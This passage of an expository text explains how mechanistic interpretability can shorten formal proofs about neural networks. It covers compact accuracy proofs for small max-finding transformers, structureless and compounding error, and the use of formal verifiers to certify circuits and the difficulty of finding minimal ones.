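The contract a + b = 1 came from understanding what the layers do, and it replaced thousands of cases with one line per layer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested whether interpretability can shorten proofs about trained networks in the same way. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

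For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, a computer can run the model on all 16.8 million lists. This proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but its length grows exponentially with the length of the list. A shorter proof can use the model's mechanism, a single attention head that gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. A prover can check how the head treats small combinations of numbers and use the results to derive a bound on the model's accuracy for whole lists. There are only 262,144 combinations of three numbers, 64 times fewer than the lists of four.

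The shorter proofs guaranteed an accuracy below the models' actual accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds on accuracy. Interpretation therefore helps with proof in a setting where the specification is trivial and the model has one layer.

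They identified an obstacle they call structureless error. A trained weight matrix never exactly matches the simple pattern in the explanation, and the remainder has no pattern. The prover can examine every entry of the remainder, which makes the proof long, or assume the worst about it, which makes the bound loose. Worst-case errors also compound. If a proof multiplies four matrices and allows for a 10% error in each, the error in the product can reach 1.1⁴ − 1, or 46%. Large models multiply many more matrices, and nobody has found a way around this problem.

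Some of the same researchers later extended the method to networks that learned modular addition and other group operations. In the study of group operations, they could not prove any useful accuracy bound from earlier published explanations, but they could from a new one. Attempting a proof can thus show that an explanation is incomplete even if it seemed convincing in experiments.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers in this way to test circuits. They freeze the rest of the network and prove that the circuit's output differs from the full network's by at most δ on every input in a region. Researchers usually compare the two outputs only on a sample of inputs. For the proof, Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and give it to α,β-CROWN. A second guarantee requires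 the circuit to keep giving nearly the same output when the frozen activations take any values that inputs in the region can produce.

On standard image networks, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the model after extremely small changes to the input, while the new circuits came with proofs that they match the model throughout the chosen region. These proofs limit the effect of everything outside the circuit, which earlier work on circuits did not do.

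Finding the smallest such circuit is hard. Hadad and colleagues give an example with components whose outputs combine by XOR, so that two equal signals cancel. One component carries the answer and two others carry the same irrelevant signal. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but it still works if both irrelevant components are removed together. A search that removes one component at a time therefore stops with all three, although one is enough. Even that search can need a number of proofs proportional to the square of the number of components, or up to about a million for 1,000 components.

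Each of these proofs covers the full network as well as the circuit, so finding the circuit takes more computation than one ordinary verification. However, it can reduce the computation needed for later proofs. If the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's throughout a region, any limit that the circuit meets there with a margin of δ also holds for the network, so later proofs can use the circuit alone.
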